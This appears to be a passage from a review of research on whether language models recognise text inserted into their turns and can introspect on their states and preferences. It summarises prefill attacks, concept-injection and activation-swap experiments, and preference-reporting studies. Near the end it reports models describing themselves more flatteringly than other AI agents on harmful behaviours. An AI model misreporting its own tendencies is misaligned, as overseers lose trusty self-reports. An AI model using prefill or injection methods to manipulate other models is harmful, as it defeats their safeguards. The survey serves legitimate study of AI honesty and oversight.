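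Wang and colleagues also tried warning Claude at the start that someone might insert text. With the warning, Claude disowned 24 to 28 percentage points more of the inserted text that opposed its preference. The warning also raised the share of unaltered conversations in which Claude moved away from its own earlier reply, from 1% to 12%.

Other questions are about intention instead of authorship. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) reports that ten open-weight models claimed an average of 25.3% of responses that someone else had begun, and that the same models answered differently depending on whether the question was about intention or tampering. The two questions can have different correct answers, since a model could reasonably endorse a sentence it didn't write, or admit to having written one by accident. A claim rate therefore applies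 only to the question used, and comparing two models requires asking them the same one.

### Claiming the better work

A model may also claim an output as its own because the output is good. Wang and colleagues showed each model long records of attempts to fix real software problems, some its own and some by other models, and asked whether it had produced them. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts.

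This habit can produce a claim gap without self-recognition. Suppose a model claims 80% of successful attempts and 40% of failed ones, whoever made them. If 70% of its own attempts succeed, it claims 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% of them. If only 40% of the other model's attempts succeed, it claims 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56% of those. The gap is 12 points, and it would be negative if the other model's attempts succeeded more often. Comparing successes only with successes and failures only with failures removes this effect.

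Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned almost every attempt in the software test, including most of its own successes. Yet it ranked first among fourteen models in another test, in which the researchers replaced one turn in an otherwise fixed conversation. Its AUROC there was 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so its low claim rate in the software test didn't reflect a general inability to tell the texts apart. But when the researchers only asked models to continue, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were the only ones that ever remarked on a replaced turn, and they rarely did.

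Accidental clues can affect a model's verdict as much as the quality of the answer. The software that replayed some conversations had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags when it explained its verdicts, and it claimed messages as its own at different rates after the researchers removed the tags.

The link between ownership and quality was already present in older models. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) asked ten models to write questions that would help them recognise their own answers. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Each then had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

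Some models did better than chance on average, but others did worse. When choosing between an answer from Claude 3 Opus and one from GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus picked its own 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own only 30% of the time. A model that couldn't recognise its own writing would be right half the time, so GPT-3.5 must have used some difference between the answers and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Across all ten models, most of the claimed answers came from the models that ranked highest on public leaderboards, with GPT-4 as the main exception.

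Davidson and colleagues then asked each model which answer it preferred, and the overall pattern stayed the same. They concluded that the models were picking the best answer, whoever had written it. A strong model that does this will appear to recognise itself whenever its rivals are weaker. The models in this study are old, and the newer ones that Wang and colleagues tested can sometimes do more than pick the best answer, but a test of self-recognition still needs rival answers of equal quality.

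A test of this also needs answers of equal length. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, found that this small model could usually pick its own text from a pair, whether the other text came from a person or another model. But its texts were often longer, and it used length as a clue. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from human writing, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell its writing from that of other chat models.

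Length can be a valid clue, because knowing that one tends to write at length is a kind of self-knowledge. The chat model correctly associated longer texts with itself, so it may have learned something about how it writes. The version without chat training also relied on length, but it attributed the longer texts to someone else. The chat model's own texts were much more predictable to it than human ones, yet its answers hardly reflected this. In most comparisons, it would have done better if it had always identified the text it found more probable as its own.

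## Can a model check an output against what it was about to say?

Most of the clues that gave away inserted answers in the previous experiments were in the text. To test whether a model can use anything else, researchers keep the text fixed and change the network's internal activity. If the model's verdict on an answer then changes, the verdict must depend on something that a reader of the transcript couldn't see.

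### Four criteria for introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets four criteria for calling a model's description of its own internal state introspective. Two of them are that the description must be accurate and that it must be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. A model's statement that it is a transformer, the usual type of network for language models, is accurate but not grounded if the model says so only because it learned to in training.

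The internality criterion requires the state being described to influence the description inside the network, not through text the model has already produced. A model that writes "Forest", reads the word and then reports a preference for forests fails this criterion, even if it does favour forests.

Finally, the description must come from a metacognitive representation, which means the model must register its own state before putting it into words. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because the stimulation has made that the most likely next word. Its answer is accurate and grounded, but the model didn't recognise its state before it finished the sentence. Lindsey acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence that models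 meet this criterion.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard. They require privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the model's input. That input includes the user's question and the model's earlier replies. A model can therefore satisfy internality by ignoring its own answer and still lack privileged access, because the question contained everything it needed. They also require something close to a metacognitive representation, and they doubt that accurate reports can ever establish it. A simple alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activity gets too strong would also be accurate, but it wouldn't monitor anything in their sense.

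### Planting a word before the answer

Lindsey's main tool is concept injection, which adds the activity pattern of a known concept to the network. To get the pattern for "bread", he asked the model "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activity just before its reply. He then subtracted the average activity for the same request with other words. If v is the resulting pattern and h is the activity at some token in one layer of the network, injection replaces h with

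h′ = h + α × v,

where α sets the strength.

Lindsey used it to study intended and unintended outputs in the "bread" experiment described at the beginning, where the experimenter filled in an unrelated word as Claude's response to a sentence. The experimenter then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude models typically called the word an accident when nothing had been added to their activity. Lindsey then repeated the conversation word for word, but added the pattern for that word to the model's activity at the tokens of the sentence, before the answer.

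He did this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and used another model to judge the replies. He measured the apology rate, the share of replies in which the model called the word an accident, so a lower apology rate means a higher claim rate. When the planted word matched the forced one, Claude Opus 4.1 apologised significantly less often, but only if the injection was in a certain range of layers. The effect was greatest just past the middle of the network.

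Lindsey ran three checks to narrow down the explanation. First, he injected the pattern for a different, random word, in case any disturbance would make the model more willing to accept its answer. He compared models by how far the matching word reduced apologies below the lower of two rates, the one with a random word and the one with no injection. Second, he injected the matching word at the tokens of the follow-up question, after the forced answer. This had no similar effect, so having "bread" active while the model judges its answer isn't enough to make the model accept it. Third, he asked the model to copy out the sentence, to make sure the injection hadn't overwritten it.

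Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest reductions, and many other Claude models showed some. But each model's figure is its best result across all layers and strengths, and selecting the best result can make chance variation look like an effect. Suppose a model apologises 90% of the time regardless of what is injected. With 50 trials per setting, the rate would typically vary by about four percentage points by chance, and the lowest of 20 settings would average about 82%. Small reductions in the other models may therefore be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for Opus 4.1 because its effect appeared across a range of layers.

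Some of the reasons that Opus 4.1 invented for the planted word were more convincing than others. In one example, it confidently told a plausible story. In the "bread" example, it began a story, recognised how odd it was and backed away from it. Lindsey didn't count such retreats as apologies, so the claims include some that the model didn't stand by.

Lindsey suggests that the network makes the comparison through attention, which lets each token gather information from earlier ones. At every token, each layer stores a "key", which works like a label, and a "value", which holds the content. For a later token, the layer computes a "query" and retrieves the values whose keys match it best. If the query represented the word that appeared and the key represented the word the network had predicted, a good match would indicate that the word was intended. Lindsey didn't trace this mechanism in the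 network.

Models can also answer the same follow-up question by drawing on something other than a prediction. Nguyen and colleagues asked open models this question, word for word, after harmful replies. When they removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests from six of those models, the gap in claim rate between natural and prefilled replies fell to almost zero. These models therefore seem to have relied largely on whether the text was something they should have refused.

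### Settling on a topic before the first word

Researchers can also look for a leaning the model already has, rather than planting a word. For *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) wrote eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other named one ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). They collected 50 answers to each open prompt at temperature 1, both from a model trained as an assistant and from its base model, which had only learned to continue text.

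In all eight domains, the assistant model chose its favourite topic more often than the base model did, and it covered fewer topics. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the assistant model commits to a topic before it writes its first token.

The result partly supports this. When the same prompt is run repeatedly, only the random draws differ. If nearly every answer is about the same food, the prompt almost determines the choice. But that doesn't show that the network represents the food before it starts to write. It might write "The food I've chosen is" and compute the food only at the next word, with the same result each time.

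To test whether the model had planned its answer, Asvin G. and Lindsey tried to disrupt any plan it had by placing an opening such as "Haggis is" in its turn. They then measured the model's uncertainty as it continued, using entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.67 when two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%. In every domain, the assistant model was more uncertain after an open prompt than after one that had asked for the inserted subject, such as haggis, while the base model showed the reverse.

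An opening that conflicted with a plan would have this effect. But the two conditions also differ in their prompts, and a model may write about haggis with more certainty because the user asked for it. Using a prefill about the model's favourite food, after the same open prompt, would remove that difference.

### A signal of surprise

The network compares each word with what it had predicted. Asvin G. and Lindsey found activity in Llama-3.1-70B that tracks surprise, defined as S = −log p, where p is the probability the model had given to the word that then appeared. If the model gives "Harbour" a probability of 0.6 and "Forest" 0.4, the surprise is 0.51 when "Harbour" appears and 0.92 when "Forest" does. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is the entropy, 0.67.

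When they appended words of varying probability to a text, the model's uncertainty about the next word changed by roughly

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β,

where H is the entropy before the word, H′ is the entropy after it, and a and β are constants fitted to the data. A word that was more surprising than expected left the model less certain about what came next. Strengthening the internal pattern for high surprise also raised its uncertainty, so the pattern is a cause and doesn't merely accompany the effect. In ordinary web text β was close to zero, but at the start of an assistant's reply it was strongly negative, meaning that uncertainty dropped even after a word that was exactly as surprising as expected.

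This helps explain why models are so certain when they continue their own replies. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text, the latter equivalent to choosing evenly among almost six tokens. Each of five assistant models was also more certain on its own answers than on the other four models' answers to the same questions. This difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

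Asvin G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition because the model's predictions change even when nobody asks who wrote the text. But surprise depends only on how probable a word was, so it can't distinguish an inserted "Forest" from one the model happened to sample.

### Swapping what the model looks back at

Asvin G. and Lindsey then asked Llama-3.1-70B for an explicit verdict. They told it there was a 50% chance that someone had written the beginning of its answer, and instructed it to answer the question, analyse its answer and end by declaring it "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

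While the model was doing this, they replaced the keys and values stored at the user's prompt with those from the other prompt in the pair. The visible text stayed the same, but whenever the model attended to "Think of a food", it retrieved information computed from "Describe haggis". They could make the swap after the model had finished its answer, as it began its analysis.

When Llama had chosen a food freely, it normally answered "not prefilled", but swapping in the haggis information could make it answer "prefilled". This reversal occurred in all eight domains for at least one timing of the swap, and in five when the swap was at the first token of the answer. The figure of five is a fairer measure of the effect's reliability because it doesn't depend on picking the best timing for each domain.

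The swap also worked in the other direction. When the experimenters inserted an opening about haggis after the open prompt, Llama gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in five domains, chosen because short insertions reliably triggered detection there. Swapping in the haggis information lowered the probability to below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

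Llama must have compared its answer with the stored prompt information when it gave its verdict, because a late swap changed the verdict but left the activity at the answer untouched. If Llama had marked the answer as foreign or familiar while producing it, and read off that mark when asked, the late swap would not have changed the verdict.

This is one reason to think that the report doesn't rely on the surprise signal, which arises as each word comes in. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this more directly by separating the part of the swap's effect that lay along the directions in which the network represents surprise and entropy from the rest. Adding only the surprise and entropy part didn't change the verdict, while adding only the rest reproduced the whole effect. A model can therefore become less certain after an inserted opening without reporting the insertion, or report it for other reasons.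 Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that this may explain why the small Llama model described earlier made so little use of predictability when it picked out its own texts.

The split applies only to what the model takes in from the swapped prompt. As described, it doesn't prevent later layers from computing a surprise signal from that information before the verdict. There is good evidence that the swap doesn't transfer surprise, but weaker evidence that surprise plays no part in the comparison.

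### An intention or a different question?

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored prompt information as the model's intent. But that information came from a prompt that named the topic, so it also contained the question. After the swap, Llama was in much the same position as a reader who believes the user asked for a description of haggis. The table shows what such a reader would find.

| Prompt information in store | The answer | Llama's verdict | Does the answer fit that prompt? |
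|---|---|---|---|
| "Think of a food" (original) | The food Llama chose | Not prefilled | Yes |
| "Describe haggis" (swapped in) | The food Llama chose | Prefilled | No, it is about the wrong food |
| "Think of a food" (original) | Haggis, inserted | Prefilled | Yes, though the opening may look odd |
| "Describe haggis" (swapped in) | Haggis, inserted | Not prefilled | Yes |

A careful reader with no access to any intention would give both of the verdicts that follow a swap. If someone asks about haggis and the reply discusses pizza, such a reader would conclude that something has gone wrong with the reply. The experiment therefore shows that Llama checks its answer against its stored representation of the user's prompt. It leaves open whether Llama also recalls what it was about to say.

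Haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food" without a swap, yet Llama flagged it. It may have detected that it would rarely pick haggis. But the inserted openings came from answers to a different question, so the abruptness of "Haggis is" as a reply to this prompt may also explain the flag. In an example with an open prompt about physics, Llama began its own answer by announcing the concept it had chosen. In another example, about colours, it said "prefilled" and explained that its first sentence was more poetic than usual. It didn't mention planning another colour, but the instructions had told it to look for changes of style, so its explanation may reflect those instructions.

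Singh and colleagues found that the same confusion between internal states and input had affected other experiments. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), a model saw sentences with labels calculated from its own internal activity and learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Simple classifiers given only the sentences' words did as well or better, so the model could have succeeded without access to its activity. When Singh and colleagues defined the labels in a way unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

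A cleaner version of the swap would use two prompts that name no topic but lead the model to different choices, so that a reader couldn't tell from either prompt which food to expect. If the model still rejected an answer that didn't match its stored leaning, the information about that leaning must have come from the network.

### The same question about the planted word

Lindsey's injection experiment does better on this point. The conversation doesn't mention bread before the forced answer, so a reader of the transcript would call the word an accident with or without the injection. The change in Claude's answer depended on internal activity that the text couldn't reveal, so the experiment shows privileged access as well as internality.

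It is less clear what the planted activity represents. The pattern for "bread" came from the moment when a user had asked about bread and the model was about to talk about it, so it could represent "I am about to say bread" or "this text has to do with bread". Lindsey added it to the tokens of the sentence, which come before the point where the network predicts its answer, so he may have made the sentence itself seem related to bread. The copying test shows at most that the words of the sentence survived, and the network could have kept them while associating the sentence with bread.

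On that reading, Claude could have worked out its answer again from the altered sentence and found that "bread" was a natural response. The earlier comparison between recalling an intention and working out the answer again depended on the second method starting from the raw words. If it starts from the network's processed version of the sentence, planting a word there will change its result too.

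The two readings are close in this task because Claude had to say what came to mind, and if the sentence had come to suggest bread, then bread was what came to mind. The readings differ more when a model is asked for a preference. An experimenter who planted "forest" while a model read a question about harbours and forests might make it think of forests without making it favour them. If the model then claimed a forced "Forest" as its own choice, it would be mistaking a thought for a preference.

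Letting Claude answer freely under the same injection would help test its claim that it meant to say the word. If injecting "bread" makes Claude much more likely to say "bread" in its free answer, the claim is close to the truth, because the injection made Claude inclined to say it. If the injection hardly affects the free answer but still leads Claude to accept the forced one, the claim doesn't reflect what Claude was about to say.

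### Do models recognise the concept or only a disturbance?

Most of the replications and critiques concern a simpler experiment from the same study. Lindsey told Claude that he might inject a "thought" into its network and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output. None of the released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

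Models seem to name an injected concept less reliably than they detect an injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%. Neither gave any false alarms, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials, and Llama in at most 12.9%. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of the real concept.

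These rates count only coherent replies, and strong injections often make replies incoherent. The researchers accepted injection strengths at which as few as 5% of replies in a given layer were coherent, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a model would report an injection across all its replies.

Even when a model names the injected concept correctly, it may not have recognized it. For injections in one layer, Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply and its correct ones about 43 words in. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected the injection almost as often, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the middle or later layers. The continuing injection seems to have gradually pushed the word into the reply, as in the "love" example. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something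 is unusual without knowing what it is.

Lederman and Mahowald's controls also raise doubts about detection. They injected a concept into Qwen and asked it whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen answered yes as often as when it was asked about itself. At one of the layers where it answered yes more often about itself, it also claimed in 29% of replies to feel as though it had hands. In an earlier version of their work, they had taken the higher rate of yes answers about Qwen itself as evidence that it had direct access to its internal states. But the question about another model had used a long prompt, and they lost confidence in this interpretation after finding that longer prompts lowered the rate even when the question was about Qwen.

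Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injected concept from a manipulated prompt. In some trials they injected a concept, and in others they only wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which both appeared to pass the original test, often also reported an injected thought when only the prompt had been manipulated. When the models could choose between "manipulated prompt", "injection" and "neither", Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither". Passing the original test therefore doesn't show that a model can specifically detect interference with its internal activity.

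*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another possibility, called probability matching, which Lederman and Mahowald investigated. A planted concept may make the model assign a low probability to the prompt's ordinary words, and the model may report an anomaly because of those words. It would then be reacting to the text, as processed in a disturbed state, without detecting the disturbance itself. An odd word in the conversation isn't enough to cause a report, though. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced the "Ok." a model would have given in an earlier turn with "Bread.", neither model they tested reported an injected thought unless there had been an injection.

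Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the intended-output experiment. Detecting only that something is unusual would not explain why a model accepts "bread" when the planted word is "bread" but rejects it when the planted word is "silver", so the content of the injection must matter. But the content would also matter if the planted word had changed how the model understood the sentence, and these critiques don't address that explanation.

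Success also varies widely with the concept. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that the small model Gemma 3 12B identified the correct position in 84% of injection trials for one set of concepts and 18% for another. An average over one set of concepts may therefore be a poor guide to other concepts, let alone to preferences between two options.

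None of these injection and swapping experiments used a model released in 2026. Such experiments require access to a network's internal activity, so researchers outside the companies depend on open models, and Singh and colleagues note that they couldn't repeat the Claude experiment directly. Wang and colleagues tested newer Claude models but changed only the text.

### Recall or recomputation

In an ordinary conversation, a model should usually get the same result whether it recalls a leaning or works it out again, since both start from the same question. The dispute still matters, because a model that works from the question's words alone could only predict its own answers, however well.

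Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, provide evidence that a model's reports can use activity stored from earlier in a conversation. They injected concepts into the activity of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during one part of a conversation and asked about them afterwards. By default, the model reported an injection in only 0.3% of the trials that contained one. When its context included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even when the model denied an injection, its internal activity showed signs of detection, but the final layers weakened them.

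The model's answers also carried information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. This rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits with the document, compared with 3.17 bits for perfectly identifying nine equally common concepts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that this rules out generic noise. Lederman and Mahowald object that an earlier injection can make a concept more likely to come up later without the model recognising it. On either view, the stored activity affected the later answer, and a model that started again from the text alone would have had no trace of the injection.

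It is still unclear which stored activity a model uses when it judges its own output. To test this in Lindsey's experiment, an experimenter could leave "bread" planted in the sentence but restore the original activity at the last few tokens before the answer, where the network predicts the answer's first word. Claude would be reworking its answer from the altered sentence if it still claimed the forced word as its own, and using the prediction itself if it went back to calling the word an accident.

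## Can a model report its preferences without seeing its own choices?

Most of the experiments so far gave the model an output to judge. Researchers can instead ask about a preference in a new conversation that contains none of the model's choices. If the model describes its preference correctly there, it can't have inferred it from an answer in front of it. It could still guess correctly from what people or AI models usually like, so the preference should be one that nobody could guess. Researchers can create such a preference by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The examples show choices but never describe the preference behind them, and the researchers then ask the model to describe it.

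### Describing a trained habit

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, when they asked a model to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". Models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code likewise described their code as insecure.

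Researchers disagree about what these reports show. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that the lottery answer requires privileged access to the model's internals. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, allow for a simpler explanation, that training a model to take risks also trained it to call itself risk-seeking. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest how this could happen with the code. A model's pretraining text may already link unsafe code with statements about producing dangerous code, so training on one makes the other more likely.

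Atticus Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same self-description in a model that could learn to seek risk only through a single pattern added to its internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes this as a sign that the self-description is at least partly introspective. But a pattern that represents risk in general could make a model more likely both to choose risky options and to use the word "risk", without the model detecting its own tendency, as in the earlier example of the word "love".

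### Stating decision weights

A model that has to call itself risk-seeking or cautious has a good chance of being right by luck. Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked for numbers. They invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of purchase to make, such as Macbeth looking for a condo and Thor for a refrigerator. The options always differed on the same five attributes, and a random draw gave each attribute a weight between −100 and +100. The chooser takes the option with the higher score

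U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where w is an attribute's weight and x is its value on a common scale. For example, suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −60, and two condos differ only on these. One scores 1.0 for height and 0.9 for area, for a total of 26. The other scores 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 34, so Macbeth takes the small condo with the lower ceiling.

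Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each chooser, 5,000 in all, without showing the models the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each chooser, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. These estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

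In separate conversations, the models had to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported and learned weights was .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. A correlation of .50 means that the reports account for a quarter of the variation in the learned weights, so the reports were only partly accurate.

General knowledge couldn't have produced this result, because the random draw was as likely to make Macbeth dislike high ceilings as like them. However, fine-tuning might not have fully replaced a model's original preferences, and the model could have guessed what remained of them. To check, the researchers asked the same questions of the two models without the fine-tuning. These models' reports correlated with the learned weights at only .10 and −.01.

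Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights. They showed the models the correct weights for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. The best result they know of for people reporting their own decision weights is about .80.

This training also helped with 100 choosers the models had never been trained on, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlations rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, though, because a model that wasn't trained on Valjean's choices has to choose by common sense about what he would like, and it could guess the weights the same way. Comparing its reports with another model's guesses would show how much of the agreement comes from common sense.

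Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting, since fine-tuning may have taught them to report the weights as a side effect of teaching them to choose. A person who read Macbeth's 50 choices could conclude that he likes small condos and remember that as a fact about him. A model might do something similar during training and later recall the fact without examining how it decides. Singh and colleagues say the study has strong controls against inference from the prompt, but they too note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge.

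### Choosing first, describing later

Learning to choose doesn't automatically teach a model to describe its choices, since the two abilities can appear at different times. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found this by repeating the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models, and saving copies of a 32-billion-parameter model during training. In an early copy, the learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but the model's reports correlated with its learned weights at only 0.25. In a later copy, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report.

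So for much of its training, the model had a strong and consistent preference that it could barely describe. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but none became good at reporting, and two tended to report the reverse of how they chose. The 0.83 may also overstate the large model's ability, because the researchers tried 15 training setups and kept the one with the best average of choosing and reporting. A model of the same size without this tuning had only begun to report accurately.

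Atkinson and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the network. They removed the effects of training one layer at a time and found that the later copy stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the early copy. They suspect that a model can describe a preference only if the information is available before the layers that produce the words. An experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model supports this. The model failed to report accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but was much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

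They also measured whether choosing and reporting relied on the same parts of the network. They added new preferences to both copies, one chooser at a time, and kept 32 pairs in which the model built on the later copy reported accurately and its counterpart didn't. They scored how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two sets of scores. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the average similarity was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't.

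This suggests that accurate reports drew on some of the same stored information as the choices, rather than being made up separately. But all the accurate reporters came from the later copy, so other effects of longer training could have contributed to the difference. The two groups' scores also overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right description for reasons unrelated to how it chooses.

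### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

A model can describe itself accurately without using information that only it has. To test for this kind of privileged access, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared a model's predictions about its own behavior with another model's predictions about it. For example, they asked what the second character of the model's answer to a given prompt would be, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model had to reply without answering the prompt first or writing out any reasoning.

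Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour until researchers fine-tuned them on up to 30,000 examples of it. The researchers also fine-tuned a second model on the same examples, so that both had the same evidence about the first. On new kinds of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time, even though GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did (49.4% against 36.6%).

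The models' predictions also reflected how likely different answers were. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. An accurate prediction of its answer's second character would give "a" a probability of 70%. In a test of this kind, Llama's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 8.7 percentage points after training on its own behaviour. Training GPT-4o and Llama on each other's behaviour instead barely improved this accuracy. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so they didn't directly show how likely the alternatives were.

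Binder and colleagues suggest that models do this by self-simulation. The model works out afresh what it would answer, rather than recalling an earlier answer, and then extracts the second character. Self-simulation would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as whether a film review they wrote would be positive.

Song and colleagues object that a model may predict itself better because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. GPT-4o and Llama were trained on different data and behave differently, so neither is a good stand-in for the other. A fairer comparison would use a very similar model, such as a copy of the same model trained from a different random starting point. If the similar model predicts the original as well as the original predicts itself, the original's advantage came from similarity and not from access to its own internals.

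Song and colleagues measured which of two sentences each of 21 open models assigned a higher probability, and then asked each model which sentence was better English. They compared every model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. A second experiment, about which word should come next, gave the same result.

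These results don't refute Binder and colleagues' finding, because Song and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues had found little self-prediction without such training. A near-twin is also a demanding control, since few facts are true of only one of the two models. Binder and colleagues' finding would hold up under this control if a model still predicted itself better than a near-twin trained on its behaviour.

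Later results are mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's answers, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. However, the outside explanations came from different model families, so similarity could explain this advantage too.

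### Inferring a setting from a sentence

The dispute is partly about what counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition. A report counts if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. Under this definition, a report can qualify even if the model reached it by reading its own output.

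Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". The model can't look up its temperature, but the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report. When they asked about temperature without requesting a sentence, Gemini usually answered that it didn't have one.

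By contrast, they don't count Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't have done, and they consider most of the account an imitation of how human writers describe their work.

Song, Lederman and colleagues reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that a person who reads a thermometer and concludes that they have a fever hasn't introspected. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it's more reliable than anything an outsider could do with equal or less computation. A model that guesses from its own odd sentence that its sampling temperature was high wouldn't qualify, because anyone who read the sentence could make the same guess.

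They repeated the experiment with four newer GPT and Gemini models, asking for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models did no better than chance at telling very low settings from very high ones, and a model judging its own sentence did no better than other models judging it.

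On Bem's theory, a model that infers its state from its output should have discounted the odd sentence, because the request explained it. The models attributed the sentence to their temperature anyway. If they treat their choices the same way, they may report liking something that they chose only because the user told them to.

### Stated preferences and repeated choices

Fine-tuning creates preferences that are easy to test, but users are more likely to ask about a model's ordinary tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how twelve models behaved in nine sets of tests, such as how often they abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The researchers then asked each model to predict its own rates of these behaviors in different situations.

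When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.04. When they could see the exact test questions, it rose to 0.24. But their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well (0.28). Their predictions about themselves also fitted other models nearly as well as the model that made them (0.25 against 0.27). The models seem to have been describing how AI assistants usually behave.

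Asking models about themselves did make their answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate was harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The twelve models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The newest models showed no clear improvement in predicting themselves, though the data can't rule out a small improvement.

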